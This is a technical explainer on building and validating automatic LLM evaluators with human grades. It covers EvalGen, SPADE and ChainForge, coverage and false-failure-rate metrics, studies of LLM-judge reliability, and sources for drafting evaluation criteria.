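# Building LLM evaluators with human input: EvalGen and related methods

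## What an LLM evaluator is and why it needs human checking

An LLM evaluator automatically grades text written by a large language model (LLM). Developers build one when a model does the same job on many inputs and nobody can read all the results. The evaluator may be a few lines of code or a second LLM with grading instructions, and it often combines several of each. Someone has to check whether its grades match the ones a person would give.

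*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced an evaluator-building tool called EvalGen, describes a typical task of this kind. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 Amazon products with their customer reviews and had it write a sales description of each. The prompt asked for active voice, a call to action, readable subheadings and a length of around 200 words, with a limit of 300. It forbade links, invented quotations and any mention of the product's weaknesses. Two of the researchers then graded all 100 descriptions, marking 51 good and 49 bad. Many of the bad ones were too long or repeated complaints from the reviews.

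A hundred descriptions of 200 words come to about 20,000 words, which two people can read once. But a developer who rewords the prompt to keep the complaints out has to read a hundred new descriptions, because the change may have broken something that worked before. For a shop with 10,000 products, each revision produces two million words to read. Reading only a handful can mislead the developer. In an earlier study that Shankar and colleagues cite, people new to prompt writing generalised from single failures and threw out prompts that may have been good.

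### Criteria, assertions and judges

The product-description job is an example of an *LLM pipeline*, which runs a prompt template on many inputs and produces one output to evaluate for each. A *criterion* is a statement in ordinary language of one thing an acceptable output must do or avoid, such as "the description has no more than 300 words". An *assertion* is a function that checks an output against a criterion and returns pass or fail. Some assertions are ordinary code, while others call a *judge*, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. An *evaluator* is any automatic grader, whether one assertion, a set of assertions or a judge. A *grade* or *human label* is a person's verdict on an output, usually just good or bad.

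The length criterion suits code:

```python
def within_length(description):
    return len(description.split()) <= 300
```

A person cannot easily tell whether a text has 290 words or 310, but this function counts them the same way every time. The check is useful because models often miss the length a prompt sets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for summaries a tenth as long as the original article. The best model came within 10% of the target length in 60% of its first drafts, and the worst did so in 7%.

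"The description is wholly positive about the product" is a harder criterion to code. SPADE, an automatic system that preceded EvalGen, produced a Python function for it that looked for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". A function like that would fail "you won't be disappointed" and pass "the strap wears out within months". EvalGen instead selected an assertion that calls a judge. Such a judge might receive the description and a question like "Is this description entirely positive about the product? Answer yes or no." It can recognise a complaint in any wording, but the developer can no longer tell what the assertion will do by reading its code.

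### Why a judge needs checking

An LLM judge is itself a prompted model, so it can have the same kinds of faults that made an evaluator necessary, including sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, putting each item to the judge under two instructions with the same meaning, such as a pair beginning "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study also repeated each prompt unchanged to separate the effect of wording from the judge's ordinary randomness. Beyond that randomness, rewording lowered agreement between a judge's two verdicts by an average of 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions of fact and 18.1 points on ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Collapsing those ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points, which is a reason to ask a judge for pass or fail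 where a criterion allows it.

Smaller edits can also matter. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos or line breaks to the prompts of seven judges, or replaced a few words with synonyms. No judge stayed acceptably consistent on every criterion. In a follow-up test on dialogue ratings, more detailed instructions generally made the results more consistent.

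When an LLM judge compares two outputs, such as those from two versions of a developer's prompt, their order can affect its choice. Zarei and colleagues showed four judges pairs of summaries of the same news article, then showed each pair again in reverse order. When the judges couldn't call a tie, they picked the same position both times, and so reversed their preference, on 24% to 53% of pairs. The summaries were similar in length and content, so the judges probably had little besides position to go on. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "equal" and had to reason through each criterion before answering.

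Verdicts that flip are also poor evidence of which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. Stable verdicts matched the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs, while flipping verdicts matched it on 47% to 51%, which is about chance. Order affects newer models too. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. On some items Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, and in 92% of those cases its explanation for the correct choice had identified the flaw.

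Running an LLM judge several times tests whether its verdicts are repeatable, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two judges each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The raters agreed closely with each other, so human inconsistency does not explain the gap. Both judges were small, older models grading the output of an even weaker one, so the exact figures would not carry over to a current frontier model.

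The gap does appear elsewhere. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked problem passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. Its marks on repeated runs matched each other with an average F1 of 0.78 (F1 combines missed and spurious marks into one score, where 1 is best). Against human marks on the Hausa stories, the F1 was 0.08, or 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found something similar when models answer questions instead of grading. GPT-4.1 answered most of a set of graduate-level science questions the same way in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

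Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n measurements with average correlation r, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), also gives 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5. They propose using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the shared mistakes.

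LLM judges can still be useful. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain-imaging data, reports a hand audit of 272 judge verdicts. The auditors confirmed 261 of them (96%), and the other 11 were off by one step of severity. But a judge can be this accurate on one task and poor on another, and the developer can't tell which without an audit.

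Published research often uses LLM judges without checking them against human judgments. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation at 43%. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. Another 179 used both judges and human evaluation without comparing them, even though about three quarters of those had measured at least one criterion both ways. Where papers did make the comparison, judges tracked human judgments moderately well on overall quality and much less well on specific criteria such as fluency and coherence. This is a concern for anyone building assertions, since each assertion tests one specific criterion.

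### Coverage, false failure rate and the alignment score

An evaluator can pass a bad output or fail a good one, and evaluators differ in which mistake they make more often. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced. Of the invalid labels, 26% were missed by all 14 models and only 2% were caught by all 14. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether evaluators can spot responses that violate human rights principles, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, so Shankar and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately, against human grades.

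*Coverage* is the share of outputs people call bad that the evaluator fails:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that the evaluator fails}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

The *false failure rate* (FFR) is the share of outputs people call good that the evaluator wrongly fails:

$$\text{FFR} = \frac{\text{good outputs that the evaluator fails}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

The *alignment score* combines them as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the FFR:

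$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{FFR})}$$

One passage of the EvalGen paper describes the score as the harmonic mean of coverage and the FFR, but the formula in its appendix uses one minus the FFR. Only the appendix version rises as wrong failures become rarer. A harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low, so an evaluator scores 0 if it passes everything (a coverage of 0) or fails everything (an FFR of 1). By contrast, if 90 of 100 outputs are good, an evaluator that passes everything is 90% accurate.

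When the evaluator is a set of assertions, it fails an output as soon as any one of them does. Suppose a developer grades ten product descriptions and runs the word-count check and the positivity judge on them, with these results:

| Output | Human grade | Word count | Positivity judge | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 380 words long | bad | fail | pass | fail |
| 2: mentions a weak strap | bad | pass | fail | fail |
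| 3: 340 words, repeats a complaint | bad | fail | fail | fail |
| 4: invents a customer quotation | bad | pass | pass | pass |
| 5: promises "no more leaking bottles" | good | pass | fail | fail |
| 6 to 10: no faults | good | pass | pass | pass |

The set fails three of the four bad outputs, so its coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. It fails one of the six good ones, for an FFR of 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The alignment score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.83 / (0.75 + 0.83), or about 0.79.

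The two mistakes need different fixes. Output 4 passed because no criterion covers invented quotations, so a better positivity judge would not have caught it. Output 5 failed because the judge misclassified a selling point as a complaint, which a clearer judge prompt might fix. Adding an assertion about quotations could raise coverage to 1, but any new assertion may also fail some good outputs. Because an output fails if it fails any assertion, adding assertions can never lower the FFR.

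The score also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though one may be more serious than the other. An evaluator with a coverage of 0.83 and an FFR of 0.25 would score the same 0.79, but it would suit a shop that most wants to avoid publishing a complaint better than one that pays to regenerate every failed description. With only four bad outputs, a single changed grade can move coverage by 0.25, so these figures are rough.

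### Where the approach came from

The first such tools, Promptfoo, ChainForge and EvalLM, came out in 2023 and were for testing prompts. Promptfoo lets a developer write a grading instruction for a judge in a configuration file, for instance "The response is not apologetic". ChainForge has a visual interface for running prompts across many inputs and scoring the results with code or a judge. EvalLM uses judges to compare two prompts on criteria that the user defines. When Shankar and colleagues reviewed such tools, they found that only EvalLM let users calculate how well a judge matched their expectations, and that its designers had left this feature out of their user study.

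In January 2024, Shankar and another group of colleagues published SPADE, which generates assertions from the history of a developer's edits to a prompt. EvalGen, published in April 2024 and built into ChainForge, adapts SPADE's method and lets the developer influence the criteria. While the system writes several candidate assertions for each criterion, the developer grades a sample of outputs. The system then uses those grades to choose which candidates to keep.

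## How EvalGen builds and selects evaluators

EvalGen is an add-on to ChainForge, where a developer builds an LLM pipeline by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a canvas. One node might hold the 100 Amazon products with their reviews and feed a prompt node, which inserts each product into the prompt template and sends the result to a model. According to the project's own description, *A Visual Programming Environment for Prompt Engineering*, ChainForge sends every combination of inputs to every model the developer selects, which makes it easier to compare prompts and model settings. EvalGen has the narrower job of producing assertions for the outputs of one prompt template.

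### One run of EvalGen

Shankar and colleagues added a Multi-Eval node to ChainForge, which holds several assertions and runs them all on the outputs of the node before it. A button on an empty Multi-Eval node opens EvalGen in a pop-up window, where the developer has three ways to start:

- *Infer*: GPT-4, an OpenAI model, suggests criteria based on the prompt.
- *Manual*: the developer writes the criteria.
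- *Grade First*: the developer grades at least five outputs before settling on any criteria.

All three routes lead to a screen that lists the criteria, each with a title, a description and a switch between code and a judge. For the product descriptions, the list might include a 300-word limit set to code and a positive tone set to a judge. The developer can reword a criterion, flip its switch, delete it or add another. The suggestions need this check because GPT-4 sometimes proposed a judge for counting words, and sometimes proposed criteria that no assertion could test. For example, an assertion can't test how quickly the model responds, because it receives only an input and its output.

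When the developer presses "Implement It", GPT-4 begins writing assertions. During the wait, EvalGen collects grades. It shows one output at a time, next to the prompt and the input that produced it, and the developer clicks Good or Bad. After clicking Bad, the developer can type a reason. The developer can also use arrows to return to earlier outputs and change their grades.

The researchers first gave this screen a progress bar that counted towards a fixed number of grades. They removed it because the time the assertions will take is unpredictable, and a developer who stopped at the end of the bar might sit idle when more grades would have been useful. The developer now stops by pressing a button labelled "I'm Tired". Fully validating an evaluator would require a person to grade every output, which would make the evaluator unnecessary. As a compromise, EvalGen collects a few grades while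 the developer is waiting anyway, which takes little extra effort.

EvalGen then shows a report card with the combined coverage and false failure rate (FFR) of the chosen assertions, measured on the outputs the developer graded. The report card also has a figure for each criterion, and hovering over one opens a small table showing where the assertion's results matched the developer's grades and where they didn't. The developer can also look through the rejected candidates but cannot swap one in from this screen.

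Back in the main window, the chosen assertions appear in the Multi-Eval node, where the developer can edit them and run them on all the outputs. ChainForge displays the results as a table with a row for each output and a column for each assertion. Most of the rows are outputs that the developer never graded, so the table can reveal problems that didn't appear in the report card. For example, if the positivity judge failed two of the 16 graded descriptions but half of the remaining 84, the developer would see the many additional failures in its column.

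In the prototype, a developer who thinks of a new criterion while grading cannot add it immediately. They have to wait for all the candidates to finish running, click past the report card, and start EvalGen again. This is awkward because grading often prompts new criteria, as the study with nine practitioners found.

### What became of EvalGen in ChainForge

The Multi-Eval node reached ChainForge's users before EvalGen did. ChainForge's *Releases* (2025) list it as a beta feature in version 0.3.1.5, from April 2024, when the EvalGen window was not yet available. The developers had a version of EvalGen on a separate branch but could not merge it directly because they had just rewritten ChainForge's whole interface in TypeScript. By June 2025, ChainForge's source code included EvalGen's screens for criteria selection, grading, feedback and the report card. As of January 2026, the newest version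 in the release notes was 0.3.6, from May 2025, so it is worth checking that EvalGen works with current models before relying on it, though the method is simple enough to rebuild elsewhere.

### Writing and choosing the assertions

For each criterion, EvalGen sends GPT-4 one request for several candidate assertions. Relying on a single candidate would be risky because it might not match what the developer meant, and because GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that could not run, for instance by calling a library function that does not exist.

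EvalGen receives the candidates as a stream of text and runs each one on all the pipeline's outputs as soon as it is complete. It discards any candidate that crashes and tracks the share of outputs that pass each remaining one. The EvalGen paper calls this pass rate *selectivity*, a slightly confusing name, since an assertion with high selectivity fails few outputs.

Every new grade updates the alignment score of every candidate. When the developer stops grading, EvalGen keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each criterion. The developer can also set a limit on the FFR, which rules out candidates that wrongly fail too many good outputs. In outline, EvalGen does this once per criterion:

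```python
def choose(candidates, grades, ffr_limit):
    allowed = [c for c in candidates
               if ffr(c, grades) <= ffr_limit]
    return max(allowed, default=None,
               key=lambda c: alignment_score(c, grades))
```

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, also describes the rule as picking the candidate with the highest coverage among those with an FFR of at most 20%. This can lead to a different choice than the alignment score. Suppose one candidate has a coverage of 0.90 and an FFR of 0.19, and another has a coverage of 0.85 and an FFR of 0.05. The first has higher coverage, but the second has an alignment score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the first. For someone rebuilding EvalGen, the alignment score is the safer default, because the coverage rule ignores differences in FFR among candidates within the 20% limit.

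EvalGen's rule applies the FFR limit to each assertion separately, but the set fails an output if any assertion fails it. Four assertions that each wrongly fail 20% of the good outputs would together fail 80% of them if their mistakes never overlapped. A developer who can tolerate an overall FFR of 20% should check the whole set's FFR on the report card and, if it is too high, tighten the limit or drop an assertion. SPADE avoids this problem by using optimisation to choose the whole set at once. EvalGen's rule takes less computation, and the system can apply it again after every click.

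EvalGen uses the developer's grades only to choose among candidate assertions. It does not include the grades or the developer's typed reasons when it asks GPT-4 for assertions. If all the candidates for a criterion share the same misinterpretation, more grading cannot fix it. Several of the nine practitioners had this problem with code assertions and could not see why their grades had so little effect.

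### What a thumbs-down says about one criterion

A developer using EvalGen grades whole outputs, and EvalGen uses those grades to choose assertions for individual criteria. Shankar and colleagues considered asking for a grade on each criterion but decided it would take too long. They call the whole-output grades noisy but informative, and how informative a grade is depends on which button the developer pressed.

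A thumbs-up is fairly easy to interpret because EvalGen assumes that a good output meets every criterion. If a candidate evaluator fails an output that a person approved, EvalGen counts that as a mistake. The assumption can be wrong when a person can't judge a criterion by eye. If a developer approves a 310-word description without noticing that it is too long, a correct word-count function will fail the description and EvalGen will lower the function's score.

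A thumbs-down means that the output broke at least one criterion, or perhaps a rule that nobody has written down, but it does not show which. EvalGen still counts every bad output when it calculates a candidate evaluator's coverage, including outputs that were bad for reasons unrelated to that evaluator's criterion.

The ten product descriptions graded earlier show the effect. Four were bad: output 1 was too long, output 2 mentioned a weak strap, output 3 was too long and repeated a complaint, and output 4 invented a quotation. A function that correctly enforces the 300-word limit fails only outputs 1 and 3. Its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5 and its FFR is 0, so its alignment score is 0.67 even though it makes no errors about length.

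A low score does harm when a wrong candidate for the same criterion scores higher. Suppose GPT-4 also wrote a version with a limit of 250 words, that output 4 has 270 words, and that output 2 and all the good descriptions have fewer than 250. The faulty function would fail outputs 1, 3 and 4, giving it a coverage of 0.75 and a score of 0.86, so EvalGen would choose it over the correct one. On later batches, it would fail acceptable descriptions of 260 or 290 words.

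Rare faults cause a related problem. The product prompt forbids links, but a sample of 16 descriptions may not contain any. A correct link detector then passes everything, so its coverage and alignment score are both 0. A function that always returns "pass" gets the same score. A detector that mistakes a missing space after a full stop for a web address could score higher than both by failing one description that was bad for another reason.

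Whole-output grades are much better suited to measuring a complete set of assertions than individual ones, because the set is supposed to fail an output if anything is wrong with it, which is also what a thumbs-down means. The coverage and FFR of the whole set are therefore easier to interpret than the figures for each criterion. To check an individual assertion, a developer can read its code, or look at the outputs that a judge failed and see whether they broke that particular criterion. A tool could also have the user select which criterion the output broke after each thumbs-down, which would add one click per bad output.

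### Choosing which output to grade next

Developers grade only a small sample of outputs, so the choice of sample matters. EvalGen scores how likely each output is to be bad, based on which candidate assertions it fails and how often those assertions fail outputs in general. A failure from an assertion that passes almost everything is stronger evidence of a bad output than a failure from one that rejects most outputs. An assertion that fails every output has a pass rate of 0 and gets no weight, because its failures don't help distinguish bad outputs from good ones.

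The paper prints the formula for this score as follows, where F is the set of candidate assertions and f(e) is 1 if assertion f passes output e and 0 if it fails:

$$\sigma(e) = \sum_{f \in F} \text{selectivity}(f) \times f(e)$$

This adds up the pass rates of the assertions that the output *passes*. But the accompanying text describes a score of 0 as meaning that no assertion failed the output, and a high score as a sign of trouble. For that to be true, the sum has to run over the assertions that the output fails:

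$$\sigma(e) = \sum_{f \in F} \text{selectivity}(f) \times (1 - f(e))$$

With three candidates whose pass rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the two formulas give these scores:

| Output | Pass rates of the candidates that fail it | Corrected score | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| D | none | 0 | 1.6 |

The corrected formula ranks output A first because A failed an assertion that nearly all the other outputs pass. The printed formula ranks output D first, even though D failed no assertions. The printed formula always reverses the corrected order, because each output's two scores add up to the same total (1.6 in this example).

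Neither version of the score is a probability. The corrected score can exceed 1, and it grows with the number of candidates. If GPT-4 writes six candidates for the word limit and two for positivity, an overlong description can fail six, while a negative one can fail at most two. Averaging the results within each criterion before adding them would remove this imbalance.

Shankar and colleagues considered four policies for using the score:

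- *Random* ignores it and picks any output.
- *Highest* picks the outputs most likely to be bad.
- *Lowest* picks the outputs that failed nothing, or failed only assertions that reject a lot.
- *Alternating* switches between the high and low ends.

EvalGen uses the alternating policy to try to collect a balance of good and bad grades, though the paper does not claim that this policy is the best. The misprint affects this policy least, because reversing the order only changes which end of the ranking comes first. EvalGen was designed not to show the developer outputs from the middle of the ranking. The uncertain cases are not all there, because a low score means only that the candidate evaluators detected little wrong with an output, not that the output is good.

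The researchers compared the policies by running each one ten times on the product descriptions and ten times on a set of medical summaries. Each trial used 16 grades to choose among the same candidates, and the researchers then measured the chosen set on all the outputs. Random sampling gave results that varied widely between trials. The other three policies consistently scored higher, but alternating was not consistently the best of them.

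The ten trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests because, with the candidates fixed, each of the three score-based policies picks the same outputs every time. The test therefore has only one result per policy on each task, six in total, to compare with the spread of the random trials. A new batch of outputs or a new set of candidates could change all six. In live use the choices vary more, because the scores shift as candidates arrive and the first one or two outputs a developer sees are more or less random.

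The alternating policy can also make the report card too optimistic. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are bad, and the assertions fail 20 of those and no others, so their true coverage is 0.5. If the developer grades 16 outputs chosen by alternating, eight come from the 20 that the assertions fail, and all eight are bad. The other eight come from the 80 that pass every assertion, of which a quarter are bad, so about two of them are bad. The assertions therefore fail eight of the ten bad outputs graded, and the report card shows a coverage of 0.8. A random sample would give a noisier but unbiased estimate. It therefore makes sense to let EvalGen pick the outputs when choosing assertions, and to grade a separate random sample when estimating how good the chosen set is.

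### The comparison with SPADE

As a sanity check before their study with practitioners, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. They wanted to make sure that flaws in the implementation would not distort the study. One task used the set of 100 product descriptions. In the other, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted six items, including symptoms, new medications and follow-up instructions, from each of 84 records of doctor–patient conversations. The prompt set a target length of around 150 words and prohibited personal details such as the patient's name, age or gender. The two researchers who graded the descriptions also graded these summaries and marked 27 of the 84 bad, often because they contained personal information.

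SPADE generated its own criteria and received every grade. The researchers first set its FFR limit at 10%, which worked for the medical task, but SPADE could not find an acceptable set of evaluators for the product task until they raised the limit to 40%. They then ran EvalGen with the same limits and only 16 grades per task, and supplied the criteria themselves. The criteria for the medical summaries were word count, the presence of all six items and the absence of personal information. The criteria for the product descriptions were word count, Markdown formatting, no links and no negative reviews. A judge checked the last criterion in each list.

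| Task and system | Bad outputs | Assertions | Coverage | FFR | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 27 of 84 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.483 |
| Medical, SPADE | 27 of 84 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.483 |
| Product, EvalGen | 49 of 100 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.665 |
| Product, SPADE | 49 of 100 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.543 |

The alignment scores here are recalculated from the coverage and FFR, and they agree with the published ones. The FFR of 0.10 for the medical summaries is slightly off. There were 57 good summaries, and wrongly failing five of them would give an FFR of 0.09, while failing six would give 0.11. The difference changes the alignment score by less than 0.01.

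EvalGen did clearly better than SPADE on the product task. Its assertions caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, while SPADE's caught 24. Both sets wrongly failed 20 of the 51 good ones, or about four in ten. If a shop published only the descriptions that passed, 30% would be bad with EvalGen (13 of 44) and 45% with SPADE (25 of 56), which is only slightly better than the 49% if it published everything.

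On the medical task the two systems tied, and neither did well. Each missed 18 of the 27 bad summaries, which would be hard to accept in any check meant to protect patients' privacy. The alignment score of 0.483 also looks better than it is. An evaluator that failed outputs by coin toss would, on average, have a coverage of 0.5 and an FFR of 0.5, for an alignment score of 0.5. The medical assertions carry some information, since they fail a third of the bad outputs and only a tenth of the good ones. The score doesn't reflect this because it isn't corrected for chance, so a developer should always look at coverage and the FFR alongside it.

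EvalGen's sets are smaller partly because it keeps only one assertion per criterion. The researchers supplied three criteria for one task and four for the other, which fixed the number of assertions in advance. SPADE's longer lists also included some assertions that a person might well have removed, such as a check for neutral tone in the medical summaries, and SPADE split the check for the six items into more criteria than it needed.

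The choice of criteria is a bigger problem for the comparison. The same research team graded the outputs and wrote EvalGen's criteria, so they were in a good position to know which faults were common. The result shows that a short list of well-chosen criteria can beat a longer, automatically generated one, but not whether an ordinary developer using EvalGen would come up with an equally good list.

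The difference in grades favoured SPADE, which chose its assertions using every label in the dataset and was then measured against those same labels, while EvalGen used only 16. That makes EvalGen's lead on the product task more impressive. But the systems differed in several other ways, so the test does not show which difference produced the lead. EvalGen used human criteria and a different selection rule, and it detected complaints with a judge, where SPADE used a phrase search. Complaints were one of the most common faults in the descriptions, so that judge alone may account for much of the gain. Giving SPADE the researchers' criteria, or EvalGen the automatic ones, would have helped to show how much the human input contributed.

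The comparison covers only two tasks, with one reported result for each system on each task, so it is best read as a demonstration that EvalGen's method can work. The results are also dated. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all 184 outputs and GPT-4 wrote EvalGen's assertions, and newer models would make different mistakes in both roles. A team considering the method today would learn more by grading a sample of its own outputs and repeating the test with the models it uses.

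## Drafting the criteria: from the prompt, the outputs and experts

EvalGen can only choose among assertions for criteria that are already on the developer's list, so it misses any fault that the list doesn't cover, like the invented quotation in the earlier example. Developers can draw a first list from four sources, each with a typical blind spot:

| Source of criteria | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
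|---|---|---|
| The prompt's edit history | Failures that someone has already tried to fix | Faults nobody has noticed, and requirements too obvious to write down |
| A model that reads the prompt | Most of what the prompt states | Unstated requirements and specialist knowledge |
| Experts and users | Professional standards, and what readers need | Details that only come to mind when people see an output |
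| Differences between outputs | Decisions that the prompt left open | Faults that all the outputs share |

### Prompt edits as a record of failures

Developers rarely write a whole prompt at once. They try a short one, see something wrong in an output and add an instruction to prevent it. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system based on this habit. An added instruction usually reflects a failure someone saw, and models don't follow instructions reliably, so the instruction is also a good candidate for a criterion.

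Their running example is a pipeline for a film streaming service that writes a note explaining why a user might like a film. The prompt goes through seven versions:

| Version | Edit to the prompt | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a personalised note about the film | The note is relevant to this user |
| 2 | Adds: include aspects of the genre, cast and themes that match the user's interests | The note refers to these interests |
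| 3 | Adds: be concise | The note is concise |
| 4 | Sets a limit of 100 words | The note has at most 100 words |
| 5 | Replaces the second version's addition with: mention the genre and any cast shared with films the user has watched | The genre appears and the shared cast is accurate |
| 6 | Adds: mention awards or critical acclaim | The note mentions awards or acclaim |
| 7 | Adds: do not mention race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes | The note mentions none of these |

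The final prompt contains most of these instructions, but the one about themes was deleted. SPADE analyses every version partly because developers sometimes delete instructions to make a prompt cheaper to run while still expecting the same behaviour. A developer may also delete an instruction because they changed their mind, and the edit alone does not show the reason. Someone who knows the pipeline should therefore review any criterion that comes from a deleted instruction.

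To find out what kinds of edits developers make, the researchers studied 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM pipelines. Each had between three and 11 prompt versions, for tasks ranging from workout summaries to a statistics tutor. The researchers sorted the edits into nine categories:

- *Response format*: start the response with a set phrase, or return JSON.
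- *Example*: show what a good response looks like.
- *Clarification*: reword an instruction to make it less ambiguous.
- *Workflow*: tell the model which steps to work through.
- *Data integration*: add a placeholder for new input, such as the user's reviews.
- *Quantity*: set a number, such as a word limit.
- *Inclusion*: say what the response must mention.
- *Exclusion*: say what it must leave out.
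- *Qualitative criteria*: ask for a quality such as a friendly tone.

About 35% of the assigned categories concerned the prompt's structure or the output format, and 65% concerned content. Quantities, inclusions and exclusions translate almost directly into criteria. A clarification may add no new requirement, and a workflow step such as "first, analyse the viewing history" may leave nothing in the output to check.

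Shankar, Li and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write assertion functions directly from the edits, but it skipped some that the edits clearly called for. SPADE therefore first gives GPT-4 each edit along with the taxonomy and asks for as many criteria as possible in ordinary language, then asks for Python functions that implement them. For version 5 of the film prompt, one function searches the note for the name of the genre, and another asks a judge whether the shared cast members appear and are correct. GPT-4 may write several functions for a vague criterion. For "concise", it might write one that checks for a limit of three sentences, one that checks for a limit of 25 words and one that asks a judge.

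Having the criteria in ordinary language also makes it easier to tell whether an error came from the criterion or the code. For a reasonable criterion like "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote faulty functions that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated", which an off-topic response is unlikely to contain.

Edit histories also produce many near-duplicate assertions. For a lecture-summarising pipeline with 14 prompt versions, SPADE wrote ten assertions about the lecture's central thesis. SPADE's filtering step, which a later section explains, is largely meant to shorten such lists.

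Users ran a public prototype of the generator, released in November 2023, more than 2,000 times on their own prompts. Most of those runs used a single prompt version, so they show interest in automatic assertions but provide little evidence about the value of edit histories. Users downloaded the assertions in 48 runs, although others may have copied them from the screen.

### Asking a model to read the prompt

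A developer with no edit history can give a model the current prompt and ask for criteria. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for testing this approach. It contains 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared on LangChain's public hub by May 2024, with 12,623 criteria, about six per template.

One template specifies at most five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. The researchers consider the limit of five and the tone good criteria. They also accept a rule against repeating a highlight, which the prompt only implies. They reject "the highlights should be specific" as too vague to measure and "no spelling mistakes" as too general. A developer might still keep the spelling rule if mistakes would embarrass the company.

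GPT-4o wrote the dataset's criteria in three passes. It first wrote a draft, then looked for instructions the draft had missed, and finally removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. When the researchers reviewed first drafts for 20 prompts, they had to add an average of 1.35 criteria per list and remove 1.1. For 200 lists that had gone through all three passes, they added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. Two extra requests are therefore an easy way to improve criteria drafted like this.

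Vir and colleagues then used 419 of the prompts to test how closely models could match these lists in a single request. Their main measure, semantic F1, converts each criterion into a vector and finds the most similar criterion in the other list. It averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages, so missing and irrelevant criteria both lower the score.

| Model | Semantic F1 | Criteria per prompt |
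|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 28.2 |

The fine-tuned models were small enough to answer in about three seconds, while GPT-4o took nearly nine. But the lists they were trained on came from the same three-pass process as the reference answers. Their lead therefore shows that a small model can learn to imitate those lists, but doesn't show that it is better than GPT-4o at identifying what developers want. *PROMPTEVALS* warns that criteria written by a model may not capture the developers' intentions, and suggests that working with each prompt's developers would be better.

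### What experts and users add

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria that people and models write for the same tasks. They recruited five dietitians and five maths teachers as experts, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Five models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote criteria in response to a short, basic prompt.

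Each participant worked on three scenarios from one field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They first read only the prompt and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then read three model outputs and spent about 15 minutes revising the list or adding to it.

Experts used knowledge that the prompt did not contain. For a breakfast recommendation, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about whether they could understand and use the answer, and asked for things like plain language, clear headings and foods within their budget. The models mostly restated the task. Where a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting by name, a model wrote that the response should advise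 against harmful or unsustainable diets. A judge given the model's criterion would have to decide which diets those were.

The models also wrote no criteria in either phase about asking the user follow-up questions, for example about their dietary history. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 such criteria before seeing any outputs.

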